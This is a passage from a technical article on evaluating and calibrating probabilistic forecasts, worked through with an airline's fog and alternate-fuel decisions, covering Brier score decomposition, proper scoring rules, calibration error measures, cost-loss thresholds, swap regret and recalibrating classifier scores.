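Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* describes the parts more simply. Uncertainty is the score of a constant forecast of the base rate. Reliability is how much the forecaster's score would improve if each stated probability were replaced with the observed frequency of the event when that probability was forecast. Resolution is how much these corrected forecasts improve on the constant one. The skill score is the original forecasts' improvement over the constant forecast, as a fraction of the constant forecast's score, here 1 − 0.0334/0.0502, or about 0.33.

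The next table compares five ways of forecasting the same 1,000 days. One row treats the point classifier's "fog" as 100% and its "no fog" as 0%. Another uses how often fog occurred after each forecast, which was 60% of the time after "fog" and 2.4% after "no fog". The costs assume a 5% threshold, and small mismatches are due to rounding.

| Probabilities stated | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Skill score | AUC | Cost |
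|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 60% | 0 | 0.0168 | 0.0334 | 0.33 | 0.88 | $180,000 |
| 0.5%, 4%, 30% | 0.0051 | 0.0168 | 0.0385 | 0.23 | 0.88 | $255,000 |
| 2.4%, 60% | 0 | 0.0157 | 0.0344 | 0.31 | 0.77 | $255,000 |
| 0%, 100% | 0.0086 | 0.0157 | 0.0430 | 0.14 | 0.77 | $255,000 |
| 5.3% always | 0 | 0 | 0.0502 | 0 | 0.50 | $500,000 |

Merging the 1% and 10% days worsens the Brier score by only 3% but raises the dispatcher's costs by 42%. The Brier score in effect averages over users with every threshold from 0 to 1, and few of them, unlike this dispatcher, need to distinguish 1% from 10%. Nearly 90% of the second forecaster's reliability penalty comes from the 60% days, where stating 30% instead of 60% changes no decision, while the costly mistake on the 10% days adds little to the penalty. Some newer calibration measures count only the errors that make a decision worse.

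The decomposition is still useful for diagnosis. Over 86 days at Niamey, the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (52 forecasts whose spread indicates uncertainty) had a Brier score of 0.266. This was worse than the 0.244 scored by a constant forecast of the rain frequency over those days, which no one could have known in advance. The ensemble's resolution was 0.044, second best of the four systems that Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan compared, but its miscalibration penalty of 0.066 outweighed this. Statistical correction cut the penalty to 0.018 and improved the score to 0.232, despite losing some resolution.

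A skill score also depends on the forecast chosen for comparison. Siegert argues that the long-run average is often too easy to beat, because anyone can see seasons, trends and persistence in past records. Siegert's example uses forecasts of European summer temperature, judged by a counterpart of the Brier score for continuous quantities. They were 37% better than a forecast based on the long-run climate but only 23% better than a simple forecast based on the previous summer.

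Brier scores from different airports are not comparable either. At an airport with fog on 0.5% of days, a constant forecast scores about 0.005, far better than the skilful forecaster's 0.0334 in the worked example, only because fog is rarer there.

### Proper scoring rules

When forecasters are judged by a score, it matters whether they can expect to improve it by stating something other than what they believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a scoring rule proper if no other forecast has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one.

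The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof takes one line. A forecaster who believes that the chance of fog is q and states p expects a penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only when p = q. If a forecaster believes the probability is 10%, the expected penalty is 0.09 for stating 10%, 0.10 for stating 0% and 0.13 for stating 30%.

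The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not a proper score. Its expected value is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, so a forecaster who believes the chance of fog is 10% expects a penalty of 0.18 for stating 10% but only 0.10 for stating 0%. The best strategy is to state 0% whenever fog is less likely than not and 100% whenever it is more likely, which reduces the probability forecast to a yes-or-no classification. The error rate, the usual measure for classifiers, is proper but not strictly proper. An honest forecast minimizes its expected value, but so does any other forecast on the same side of 50%, so a forecaster has no reason to distinguish 1% from 45%.

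The other common strictly proper rule is the logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so a forecaster who states a 0% chance of fog and then sees fog receives an infinite penalty that no later forecasts can offset.

Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Under the Brier skill score, forecasters may gain by reporting probabilities they don't believe, but the possible gain becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows. Managers who reward forecasters on a short record would do better to use the Brier score itself.

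### Expected calibration error

Machine learning researchers usually report expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the forecasts into bins, find the absolute gap between the average forecast and the event frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the cases. For the forecaster who states 0.5%, 4% and 30%, the ECE is 0.8 × 0.005 + 0.15 × 0.06 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.028. That looks small, although the forecast on the 60% days is wrong by 30 percentage points. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests the maximum calibration error for users who fear large errors. This is the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.30 here.

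The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the forecasts are binned, and the choice of bins is arbitrary. Flach's *Classifier Calibration, Why and How?* gives an example with eight forecasts of rain, at 10, 20, 30, 40, 60, 70, 80 and 90%, where it rained only after the 40, 70, 80 and 90% forecasts. With two bins of four, the average forecasts are 25% and 75%, which match how often it rained, so the ECE is 0. Bins of two, two, three and one give an ECE of 0.10, and a separate bin for each forecast gives 0.30. Errors can cancel out within large bins, while small bins can make chance variation look like calibration error.

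Errors in opposite directions can also cancel within a bin. Suppose a model forecasts a 5% chance of fog on half the days and 15% on the other half, but fog occurs on 15% of the days in the first group and 5% in the second. In a bin from 0 to 20%, the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 10%, so the ECE is zero even though the riskier days got the lower forecast. A dispatcher who loads extra fuel when the forecast exceeds 10% would carry it on the days with 5% risk and not on the days with 15% risk.

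Chatterjee and Barber restate a theorem that no method can estimate expected calibration error (ECE) with guaranteed accuracy, however large the sample, unless the analyst assumes something about how smoothly the event frequency varies with the forecast. If a model never issues the same forecast twice, each forecast value has only one outcome, so the event frequency at that value can't be observed. Their own measure, rankECE, sorts the cases by forecast, multiplies each error (outcome minus forecast) by the next one, and averages the products. If the forecasts are calibrated, neighbouring errors are unrelated and the products average out to zero. If the forecasts are too low over some range, neighbouring errors there tend to be positive together, which raises the average. The expected value of rankECE is zero only for calibrated forecasts and never exceeds the true squared calibration error,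 though it can fall well short if the calibration error switches very rapidly between positive and negative as the forecast increases.

ECE weights each bin by its number of cases, so the most common cases dominate it. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) reports that models for recognising clinical conditions had substantially higher calibration error for the positive class than for the negative class, regardless of the number of bins. This matters in fog forecasting because fog, the positive class, is the outcome that costs money.

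### Forecasts that are calibrated overall but wrong within groups

The 150 days with a 10% forecast could look like this when the analyst splits them by season.

| Season | Days with a 10% forecast | Days with fog | Frequency of fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 50 | 12 | 24% |
| Rest of the year | 100 | 3 | 3% |
| All | 150 | 15 | 10% |

The reliability diagram and the ECE for the whole year are perfect, but the dispatcher should load the fuel only in winter. That costs $55,000, made up of $25,000 for fuel and $30,000 for the three fogs outside winter, while loading it on all 150 days costs $75,000. Seasonal errors are an even bigger problem when the decision depends on a safety limit. If 6 of the 8 fogs on the 1% days come on 200 winter days, the winter frequency is 3%, and flights leave without alternate fuel on 200 days when the risk is above a 2% limit. Combining data from two airports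 can mislead in the same way when a forecaster understates fog at one and overstates it at the other.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado call this grouping loss, the information lost when a model reduces everything it knows about a case to one number. In their example, the model gives every case a probability of 50%, although the true probability is 90% for half of them and 10% for the rest. A calibration curve cannot show this loss, and changing the 50% to another number cannot repair it. The forecaster has to use the missing information, which here is the season.

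Calibration within groups is a stricter requirement. In each group separately, fog should occur on a fraction p of the days with forecast p. Aviation forecasts are naturally grouped by lead time, the interval between the forecast and the event. Metzl, Vahid Yousefnia and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Scales Matter*, trained neural networks on satellite images and lightning records to predict the probability of lightning around the Alps up to three hours ahead. They compared a basic version with one that also received an extrapolation of the storms' movement. Both were well calibrated at 30 minutes. At 180 minutes, the basic version was overconfident for probabilities between 30% and 85%, while the version with extrapolation was well calibrated up to about 80% and overconfident above that. Despite this difference, their skill scores averaged over all lead times were nearly the same, at 0.320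 and 0.324. A dispatcher planning a flight three hours ahead therefore needs the 180-minute diagram. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) reports miscalibration separately for seven lead times.

Checking calibration within groups takes more data. Splitting the worked example's 1,000 days into four equal seasons leaves each season with about 12 days that had a 60% forecast, and about four foggy days among those with a 10% forecast. An analyst who tries enough splits will also find some group that looks miscalibrated by chance. It is safer to choose a few groups in advance, where there is a physical reason to expect a difference or a separate decision to make.

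### Checking the probabilities of rare hazards

Calibration takes more data to check for hazards rarer than fog, which occurs on 5% of days in the worked example. If an analyst counts N events, chance alone moves the count by about √N, so a 95% interval extends roughly 2√N on either side. Confirming a rate to within 20% therefore takes about 100 events, because 2/√100 = 0.2. If a system gives each flight a 1 in 10,000 probability of some serious hazard, 100 events take about a million flights. A major carrier with 2,500 flights a day would need 13 months, and the airline in the worked example, with one flight a day, would need about 2,700 years. Halving the margin to 10% takes four times as many flights. These figures are for checking a single forecast value on every flight. If the system gives 1 in 10,000 to only a tenth of flights, the airline must operate ten million flights to get a million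 with that forecast.

The usual scores are also poor at detecting errors in this range. Forecasting 1 in 1,000 when the true probability is 1 in 10,000 is a tenfold error, but it worsens the expected Brier score by less than 1%. A system that always forecasts zero for these events has an ECE of only 0.0001. The logarithmic score is the better choice for rare events because the same tenfold error worsens it by about 66%.

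Weaker claims need far less evidence. After 30,000 flights without an event, an analyst can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 10,000, because at that rate the chance of seeing none would be only 5%, but cannot tell whether the rate is 1 in 100,000 or zero. With a handful of events, an analyst can distinguish rates that differ by a factor of ten, which may be enough for a threshold decision. But a short record cannot show that a forecast of 1 in 10,000 is calibrated to within 20%.

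Passing a calibration test is not evidence of calibration. The usual tests assume calibration and look for evidence against it, so with little data almost any forecast passes. With a great deal of data nearly every useful model fails, since no model is exactly right. In *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022) propose that the analyst instead choose a tolerable error in advance and conclude that the model is good enough only if a confidence band for the whole calibration curve stays within that error. In their study of low birth weight, the standard test clearly rejected a model whose band contained the diagonal (perfect calibration) everywhere and was narrow for small probabilities, where precision mattered most.

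The bands need at least 5,000 cases to be usefully narrow, but are narrower near zero than in the middle of the scale. They also make better use of scarce events by assuming that the event becomes no rarer as the forecast rises. Under that assumption, the event can be no more frequent on days with a 1% forecast than on days with a 10% forecast, so the data at each forecast level also inform the estimates at nearby levels.

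Pooling records from many airports or airlines also brings in more events, but it averages over places where the forecasts may be wrong in opposite directions. Pooled data can therefore support a claim about the network but not about one airport. Large counts can also mislead. Metzl and colleagues tested their three-hour forecasts on more than eight billion pixels, about 1% of which had lightning, but all the pixels came from 55 days, and pixels in the same storm are not independent evidence.

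Simulation makes it easier to estimate the probability of a rare event that can be split into less rare steps. Suppose that 1 flight in 1,000 comes dangerously near another aircraft, and that a collision avoidance system fails to resolve 1 in 10 of these encounters, so that 1 flight in 10,000 has an unresolved encounter. About 100,000 real flights give the encounter rate to within 20%, and 1,000 simulated encounters give the failure rate about as precisely. The combined error is nearer 30%, but this method needs only a tenth of the flights it would take to measure the overall rate directly to within 20%. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, note that methods that sample trajectories to find failures and estimate their probability were an important part of the safety case for ACAS X, a family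 of airborne collision avoidance systems.

A simulated rate holds only for the conditions simulated, and a calibration check likewise covers only conditions like those in its data. Valentin and colleagues built a neural network that locates the corners of a runway in a camera image and estimates the uncertainty of each location. It was well calibrated on its test images, but they expect that to hold only for images like those it was trained on, and warn that on others it could be wrong while giving a low uncertainty. They therefore added a check that compares the predicted corners with the runway's known shape and rejects the result if the two disagree by more than the estimated uncertainty allows.

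## When a yes-or-no classifier is enough and when it is not

It takes long records to check calibration, and a yes-or-no classifier seems to avoid the trouble. An airline or weather service whose classifier works therefore needs a reason to replace it. The usual argument has four premises:

1. The cheapest action depends on whether the event's probability reaches a threshold, which the decision maker's costs determine.
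2. Thresholds differ between users or change over time.
3. A yes-or-no output has one threshold built in, and users cannot exchange it for their own.
4. A calibrated probability lets every user apply any threshold without loss.

If all four claims hold, forecasters should issue calibrated probabilities instead of categories. The cost-loss rule establishes the link between costs and thresholds. The claim that thresholds differ or change is easier to dispute, because it isn't true of some jobs.

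### One user with fixed costs

The airline in the worked example has a single threshold of 5%, so its fog model can output a raw score instead of a calibrated probability, as long as fog becomes more frequent as the score rises. At some score, the frequency of fog reaches 5%. A dispatcher who loads alternate fuel at or above that score makes the same choice every day as one who loads it at a calibrated probability of 5% or more.

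Choosing the threshold from the forecaster's record also works for the forecaster who understates the chance of fog. A dispatcher who trusts the stated 0.5%, 4% and 30% pays $255,000. But one who has studied the record and loads fuel whenever the stated chance is above 2% pays $180,000, the same as with calibrated forecasts.

*Classifier Calibration* (2021), a paper on cybersecurity threat scores, proves that if a recalibration keeps the scores in the same order, every cut-off on the raw score has an equivalent cut-off on the recalibrated score, with the same hits and false alarms. *Optimally Efficient Sequential Calibration of Binary Classifiers to Minimize Classification Error* (2021) proves that, for a user who only wants the fewest errors, no order-preserving transformation of the score does better than a plain cut-off.

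*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about medical scores. A score supports the best decisions at a given threshold if the event's frequency is above the threshold at every score above it and below the threshold at every score below it, even if the score is otherwise inaccurate. The point classifier in the worked example meets this condition only on average. Fog follows 2.4% of its "no fog" outputs, which is below the 5% threshold, but those outputs include days with a 10% chance of fog.

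Some decisions need only a ranking. If an airline has two spare crews to station at airports where fog may disrupt flights, and a disruption would cause the same losses at each, it should send them to the two airports with the highest scores. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) separates decisions like this, where the number of actions is fixed, from independent ones like fuel loading, where acting on one flight doesn't reduce what is available for the next.

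The classifier's owner still needs some calibration, since finding the right cut-off takes a record of scores and outcomes. The *Consequentialist Critique* cites earlier work showing that choosing the best cut-off for a poorly calibrated model amounts to recalibrating it. The owner has to get only one point on the scale right, but CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research partnership, warns that a cut-off chosen from past performance loses value if conditions change or the sample was too small.

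### Three operators and one alert

Suppose a weather service issues an alert on the 200 days when the chance of fog is 10% or 60%, and none on the other 800. The alert suits the airline that pays $500 for alternate fuel. Two other operators fly to the same airport and also lose $10,000 when they meet fog without the fuel. One flies full long-haul aircraft and must leave cargo behind to carry the fuel, which costs it $3,000 a flight. The other flies short routes with room in the tanks and pays $50 a flight to carry it.

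| Cost of fuel | Threshold | Follow the alert | Never load | Always load | Apply own threshold to the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 5% | $180,000 | $530,000 | $500,000 | $180,000 |
| $3,000 | 30% | $680,000 | $530,000 | $3,000,000 | $380,000 |
| $50 | 0.5% | $90,000 | $530,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

The long-haul operator would do better to ignore the alert than to follow it. It would do better still to load fuel only on the 60% days, but the alert does not show which days those are. The short-haul operator should load fuel every day, because even a 1% chance of losing $10,000 is worth paying $50 to avoid. If it trusts the alert, it leaves the fuel off on 800 days, and fog occurs on eight of them.

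Moving the alert's cut-off only changes which operator overspends. An alert on just the 50 foggiest days is ideal for the long-haul operator but makes the $500 airline spend $75,000 more than it needs to. If each operator can ignore the alert when a fixed policy is cheaper, together they spend $760,000 with the 200-day alert, $685,000 with the 50-day alert and $610,000 with the probabilities. Thresholds also differ widely in practice, as they did for Keith and Mason's two Qantas flights to Melbourne.

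The weather service could instead send each operator its own alert, but it would need either a calibrated probability to base all the alerts on or a separate cut-off fitted for each operator.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Against Operator-Conditioned Weather Hazards*, Kandoria, Kim and Samyal (2026) of SkyGrid describe a method that checks flight plans for air taxis and drones. It grades the weather as advisory, caution or warning against limits that each operator sets. By default, a warning begins at a wind of 50 knots, rain of 50 millimetres an hour or visibility of 1 mile. For their air taxi, it begins at 35 knots, 7.6 millimetres an hour or half a mile. These limits define how bad the weather must be to matter to a given aircraft, but not how likely it must be, because the method compares a single weather value at each place with the limits. The method accounts for uncertainty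 only in the aircraft's position and arrival time, so an operator would still need the probability of the weather itself to apply a cost-loss threshold.

### Relative value curves

A relative value curve shows which users benefit from a forecast. For each cost-loss ratio, it gives the user's saving over the better fixed policy, always acting or never acting, as a fraction of the saving from perfect information. A value of 1 means the forecast is as good as perfect information, 0 means it is no better than the fixed policy, and a negative value means it is worse (*Relative Economic Value Score*, a manual page for the forecast-checking software package scores). *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) traces such diagrams to Thompson and Brier in 1955 and Murphy in 1977.

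For the $500 airline, the best fixed policy is to always load, which costs $500,000. The 200-day alert saves $320,000 of that, and perfect foresight would save $473,500, so the alert has a relative value of 0.68. This table gives the same calculation for other users.

| Cost-loss ratio | Alert on 200 days | Point classifier (50 days) | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −0.84 | −3.85 | 0 |
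| 2% | 0.42 | −0.21 | 0.42 |
| 5% | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 30% | −0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 50% | −2.08 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 70% | −5.97 | −0.31 | 0 |

The alert helps users with cost-loss ratios between 1% and 22.5%. Fog comes on 1% of the days without an alert, so a user with a lower ratio should act every day. It comes on 22.5% of the days with an alert, so a user with a higher ratio should never act. The point classifier helps users with ratios between 2.4% and 60% for the same reason. The curve for the probabilities follows whichever yes-or-no curve is highest and never drops below zero.

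Richardson shows that a yes-or-no forecast is most valuable to the user whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate, and that its value to that user is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. The alert's maximum value is therefore 0.85 − 0.16 = 0.69, for a user with a cost-loss ratio of 5.3%.

Richardson also drew the curves for real forecasts of more than 1 millimetre of rain in a day, made five days ahead by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts in the winter of 2001–02. A single model run gave users with ratios near 0.3 up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, but gave no value to users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. The ensemble's probabilities gave every user more value and helped a much wider range of users. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of probabilities, because an ensemble also contains more information than a single run. For a fairer test,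 Richardson turned the ensemble's own probabilities into yes-or-no forecasts, using thresholds of 20%, 50% and 80%. Each threshold helped a different group of users, and fewer of them than the probabilities did.

Breaking results down by threshold can also expose faults that an average hides. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* compares official next-day thunderstorm forecasts with automated ones. The official forecasts were as good or better for most users but worse for those with thresholds between 22% and 29%. Meteorologists regularly kept the probabilities in the official forecasts below 30%.

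If users' thresholds are known to lie within a certain range, the forecaster can average the losses over that range alone, as the *Consequentialist Critique* recommends. Richardson's range for fuel loading is 1% to 12%. A score limited to that range would leave out the understating forecaster's error on the 60% days but include the error on the 10% days, which costs airlines money.

### Costs and base rates that change

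A single operator can have several thresholds. Suppose alternate fuel costs the airline $500 on half its days and $3,000 on the other half, when the aircraft is full, and that fog is equally likely on both kinds of day. Over 1,000 days, the airline pays $280,000 if it uses the probabilities and $317,500 if it uses the best single cut-off. It could fit a separate cut-off for each kind of day, but it would have to refit them when the fuel price changed. A survey also titled *Classifier Calibration* (2021) describes this as the great advantage of calibration, because a model calibrated once can be used with any decision rule.

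Calibrated probabilities can be corrected with a calculator when the base rate changes, but yes-or-no categories alone cannot. Suppose fog now comes on 2% of days instead of 5.3%, while the model's scores on foggy mornings and on clear mornings are distributed as before. The odds of fog at every score are then multiplied by 0.36, the ratio of the new overall odds (2/98) to the old (5.3/94.7). A forecast of 10% has odds of 0.111, which become 0.041, or a probability of 3.9%. The airline should therefore stop loading extra fuel on days with a 10% forecast, and keeping the old cut-off would cost it about $16,000 more per 1,000 days.

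Whether a real change works like this depends on whether the condition causes the evidence or the other way round. Flores, Smith and colleagues apply the correction where the condition produces the evidence, as a disease produces symptoms. A sensor that recognises a slippery runway from the braking of landing aircraft would be similar. A fog forecast works in the opposite direction, because the evening's humidity helps produce the next morning's fog. If a dry summer only reduces the number of humid evenings, and each one is as likely as before to lead to fog, the old cut-off remains correct. The classifier can therefore remain usable after some changes in the base rate, but its owner has to know which kind of change has happened.

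### More than two actions, and totals

Dispatchers often have more than two choices. Suppose the dispatcher can spend $150 on holding fuel, enough to circle until the fog lifts, which cuts the average loss in fog from $10,000 to $4,000. If the probability of fog is p, the expected cost is 10,000p with no extra fuel, 150 + 4,000p with holding fuel, and 500 with alternate fuel. No extra fuel is cheapest below 2.5%, holding fuel between 2.5% and 8.75%, and alternate fuel above that, so a single cut-off cannot divide the days among the three actions. On a 5% day, the two original choices each have an expected cost of $500, while holding fuel has an expected cost of $350.

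Probabilities can also be added up. If an airline has 40 flights due at 40 airports, each with a 10% chance of fog, its operations centre should expect fog at about four airports and plan crews and hotel rooms accordingly. It cannot get that estimate from the point classifier, which outputs "no fog" 40 times, or from the alert, which gives 40 warnings. A score that only ranks the flights does not help either, because the understating forecaster's 4% forecasts would add up to 1.6 airports.

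If 40 airports each have a 10% chance of fog, four will have fog on average, but planning for bad days also requires knowing whether fog tends to occur at many airports at once. If fog at each airport is independent, the chance of fog at eight or more is about 4%. If one weather system determines whether all 40 have fog or none do, that chance is 10%. Similarly, when a destination has a 20% chance of fog and its alternate has a 10% chance, the chance of fog at both is 2% if the two are independent and up to 10% if they are not.

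### The forecaster's hidden threshold

A categorical forecast has a threshold built into it, and in a TAF the forecaster on duty sets that threshold. Ross Keith tested this at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's offices in Townsville, Melbourne and Sydney. With each of the day's four routine TAFs, forecasters also recorded, to the nearest 10%, their confidence that the weather would be below the airport's alternate minimum 1, 3, 6, 12 and 18 hours later. Keith and Mason plotted hit rates against false alarm rates for individual forecasters and found significant differences in attitude to risk within every office. They concluded that forecasters differed more in their thresholds than in their skill.

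Two equally skilled forecasters can give a dispatcher the same warning but issue it at different probabilities. In the worked example, the $500 airline would pay $75,000 more per 1,000 days if its forecaster warned only on the 60% days than if the forecaster also warned on the 10% days.

The bureau could reduce the problem without publishing probabilities by telling every forecaster to warn when the risk reaches the same percentage. But forecasters who can follow that instruction can already estimate probabilities. In *Optimization of value of aerodrome forecasts*, Keith (2003) judged that the probabilities forecasters recorded were reasonably reliable, although forecasters in both Melbourne and Townsville overstated the risk, with Townsville's overstating it more.

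### Calibration and swap regret

The remaining premise, that a calibrated probability serves every user, is a mathematical theorem. A user who trusts the forecasts takes the action each day that would be best if the stated probability were true. The user's swap regret over a year is the most they could have gained by consistently changing their actions, such as leaving the fuel off on every day when they loaded it. Forecasts are calibrated if and only if no user who relies on them has any swap regret, a result that Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) credit to Foster and Vohra in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*.

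One direction follows from Simeone's result that someone who knows only a calibrated forecast can do no better than act on it. A swap uses no other information, so it cannot lower the cost.

For the other direction, suppose that fog comes on a fraction q of the days with forecast p, and q differs from p. We only need to find one user who loses, such as someone who has to name a number and is penalized by its squared difference from the outcome. As in the proof for the Brier score, naming p instead of q raises this user's average daily penalty by (p − q)².

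On the 150 days when the chance of fog is really 10%, the understating forecaster says 4%, so the dispatcher with three fuel options loads holding fuel, at an average cost of $550 a day. Alternate fuel would have cost $500 a day, so the regret over the 150 days is $7,500.

A dispatcher with only two actions can have no swap regret and still lose far more than necessary. With a 5% threshold, this dispatcher leaves alternate fuel off on 950 days and loses $230,000 to fog, but loading it on all 950 would have cost $475,000. Loading it on only the 4% days among them would have saved $75,000. Swap regret does not include this saving because it does not separate days by forecast. In *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, Hu and Wu (2024) therefore use a stricter measure, the gain from replacing each stated probability with the frequency observed when it was given.

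Their Calibration Decision Loss (CDL) is the largest such gain over all possible decisions, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so it measures the harm to the worst-affected user. Among users who stand to lose $10,000 in fog, the understating forecaster does the most harm to those with a threshold just over 30%. Such a user leaves the fuel off on all the 60% days and loses almost $150,000 more than necessary.

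CDL differs from expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between forecasts and frequencies. In one of Hu and Wu's examples, half the days have a forecast of 40% and it rains on 20% of them, while the other half have a forecast of 60% and it rains on 80% of them. The ECE is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is at least 50% loses nothing, because both forecasts are on the correct side of that threshold. Other users do lose, such as one with a threshold of 30%. Hu and Wu prove that CDL is at least the square of ECE and at most twice ECE, so here it lies between 0.04 and 0.4.

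A forecaster can protect users without perfect calibration, because only errors that change an action harm them. *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (Roth and Shi, 2024) requires forecasts to be right on average over the groups of days on which some user would take the same action, rather than at every forecast value. The forecaster issues forecasts one at a time and learns the outcome after each, and an opponent may choose the outcomes. Roth and Shi show that, under this weaker requirement, every user's regret can shrink faster than the best known methods for full calibration allow. Hu and Wu extend the result to users with any number of actions.

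### Measuring the cost of miscalibration

Nobody can estimate CDL reliably from a record of forecasts. Bairaktari and colleagues give an example in which perfectly calibrated forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Because no two forecasts are the same, an analyst with hindsight can replace each one with that day's outcome. The measured loss is then at least 1/9 however long the record is, although the true loss is zero.

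*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) describes two requirements that tend to conflict. A measure is testable if an analyst can estimate it from limited data, and actionable if a low value guarantees that decisions based on the forecasts are nearly as good as they could be. The distance to the nearest calibrated forecast is testable but far from actionable. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts a 50.01% chance of rain on half the days, when it never rains, and 49.99% on the other half, when it always does. Each forecast is only 0.01 percentage points from 50%, which would be calibrated if given every day. However, a user who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% makes the wrong choice every day.

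Rossellini and colleagues propose cutoff calibration error. For any range of forecasts, the analyst adds up outcome minus forecast over the days in that range, divides by the total number of days, and takes the absolute value. The cutoff calibration error is the largest such value across all ranges. It can be estimated, and a user who follows the forecasts loses at most twice this amount compared with following the best adjustment of them that preserves their order.

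Restricting reinterpretations to those that keep the order is reasonable, since nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. But the restriction can leave part of a loss uncounted. The earlier model forecasts 5% on days when fog comes 15% of the time, and 15% on days when it comes 5% of the time. A dispatcher who can pay $1,000 for fuel to avoid a $10,000 loss has a threshold of 10%. If the dispatcher follows the model, fuel and losses average $1,250 a day. Treating all days alike costs $1,000, the best any order-preserving reinterpretation can do, but reversing the forecasts costs $750.

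*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows that the loss can be measured if users are limited to reinterpretations that preserve the order of the forecasts, or to a somewhat wider class that crosses any threshold only a few times. The loss is not measurable if users may choose any reinterpretation that changes gradually with the forecast.

Bairaktari and colleagues allow any reinterpretation of the forecasts. They define soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL) for users who round the forecast to a grid, such as multiples of 1/64, before acting. Many days then share each rounded value, so a reinterpretation chosen in hindsight cannot be fitted to each day separately. The estimation error shrinks almost in proportion to one over the square root of the number of days, which is nearly the best possible rate. In their experiments, cutoff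 calibration error stopped tracking users' regret when the best reinterpretation changed the order of the forecasts, while SCDL continued to track it.

These guarantees are weak for decisions about rare events. The understating forecaster has a cutoff calibration error of 0.028, so the $500 airline is guaranteed to lose no more than 2 × 0.028 × $10,000 = $560 a day. That limit is higher than the $500 a day it would pay to always load fuel, and its actual loss is $75 a day. Guaranteed margins are also wide when records are short. Chatterjee and Barber prove that an analyst can estimate rankECE without assumptions, but their guaranteed margin for 1,000 days is ±0.097 at 95% confidence, and the understating forecaster's reliability penalty is 0.0051. An airline that knows its threshold can learn more by adding up what each policy would have cost. Measures that cover every user are more useful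 to a weather service, which does not know who will read its forecasts.

### Where a category is the better output

Collision alerts meet all the conditions for a classifier. A crew with seconds to react needs an instruction to climb or descend and has no time to compare a percentage with a threshold. The consequences of a missed or false alert are also nearly the same for every crew, so designers can set a single threshold. The system can still compute the alert from probabilities.

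A category also suits a decision that one person makes for everyone. An airport operator may want a probability when deciding whether to close a runway because of ice, but pilots need to know only whether it is closed.

It is less clear whether a yes-or-no classifier is enough for public warnings. Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, model users who comply less often when there are more false alarms, so a service that issues categorical warnings should not assume that everyone will act on them.

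Legal triggers need a category because an operator, an inspector and a court must be able to agree afterwards on whether the rule applied. Under the US alternate rule, a forecast visibility of 2 miles requires an alternate airport, whatever the dispatcher's costs are. The British guidance gives full weight to a 30% chance of fog. That is the long-haul operator's threshold in the example, and six times the $500 airline's. A probability issued alongside the legal category can show when it is worth loading more fuel than the rule requires.

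## Turning classifier scores into calibrated probabilities

An airline or weather service that wants probabilities often already has a classifier, and it can usually keep it. A short formula can convert the classifier's score into a calibrated probability without changing the trained model. This conversion is called recalibration, and most scores need it, even those labeled "probability".

Some training methods inherently distort scores. A decision tree sorts past days into groups using yes-or-no questions about the weather, and its score for a new day is the share of foggy days in the matching group. If the tree keeps splitting until every group is all foggy or all clear, every score is 0 or 1. A random forest averages many such trees, which pulls scores towards the middle. Boosting adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of earlier ones, and tends to produce overconfident scores.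 On five public data sets, *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.023 for random forests and 0.082 for boosted trees. With more boosting, the ECE rose from 0.061 after 10 rounds to 0.125 after 500.

For rare aviation events, the most common cause is simpler. Developers often change the base rate before they train the model.

### Training on balanced data

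A fog model can be right on 94.7% of the worked example's days by never predicting fog. To prevent this, developers often balance the training data until half the cases are foggy. They can discard clear days at random (undersampling), repeat foggy days (oversampling), or create artificial foggy days by picking random points between pairs of similar real ones (SMOTE). For example, the point halfway between a night with 98% humidity and 1 knot of wind and a night with 94% humidity and 3 knots is an artificial night with 96% humidity and 2 knots.

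The model then learns how often fog follows each kind of evening in a world where half of all days are foggy. Like any change of base rate that leaves foggy and clear days looking the same, undersampling multiplies the odds of every forecast by one factor, here about 18. Multiplying by the true base-rate odds, 5.3/94.7, undoes this. If s is the model's score and b the true base rate,

p/(1 − p) = s/(1 − s) × b/(1 − b),

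which gives

p = s·b / (s·b + (1 − s)(1 − b)).

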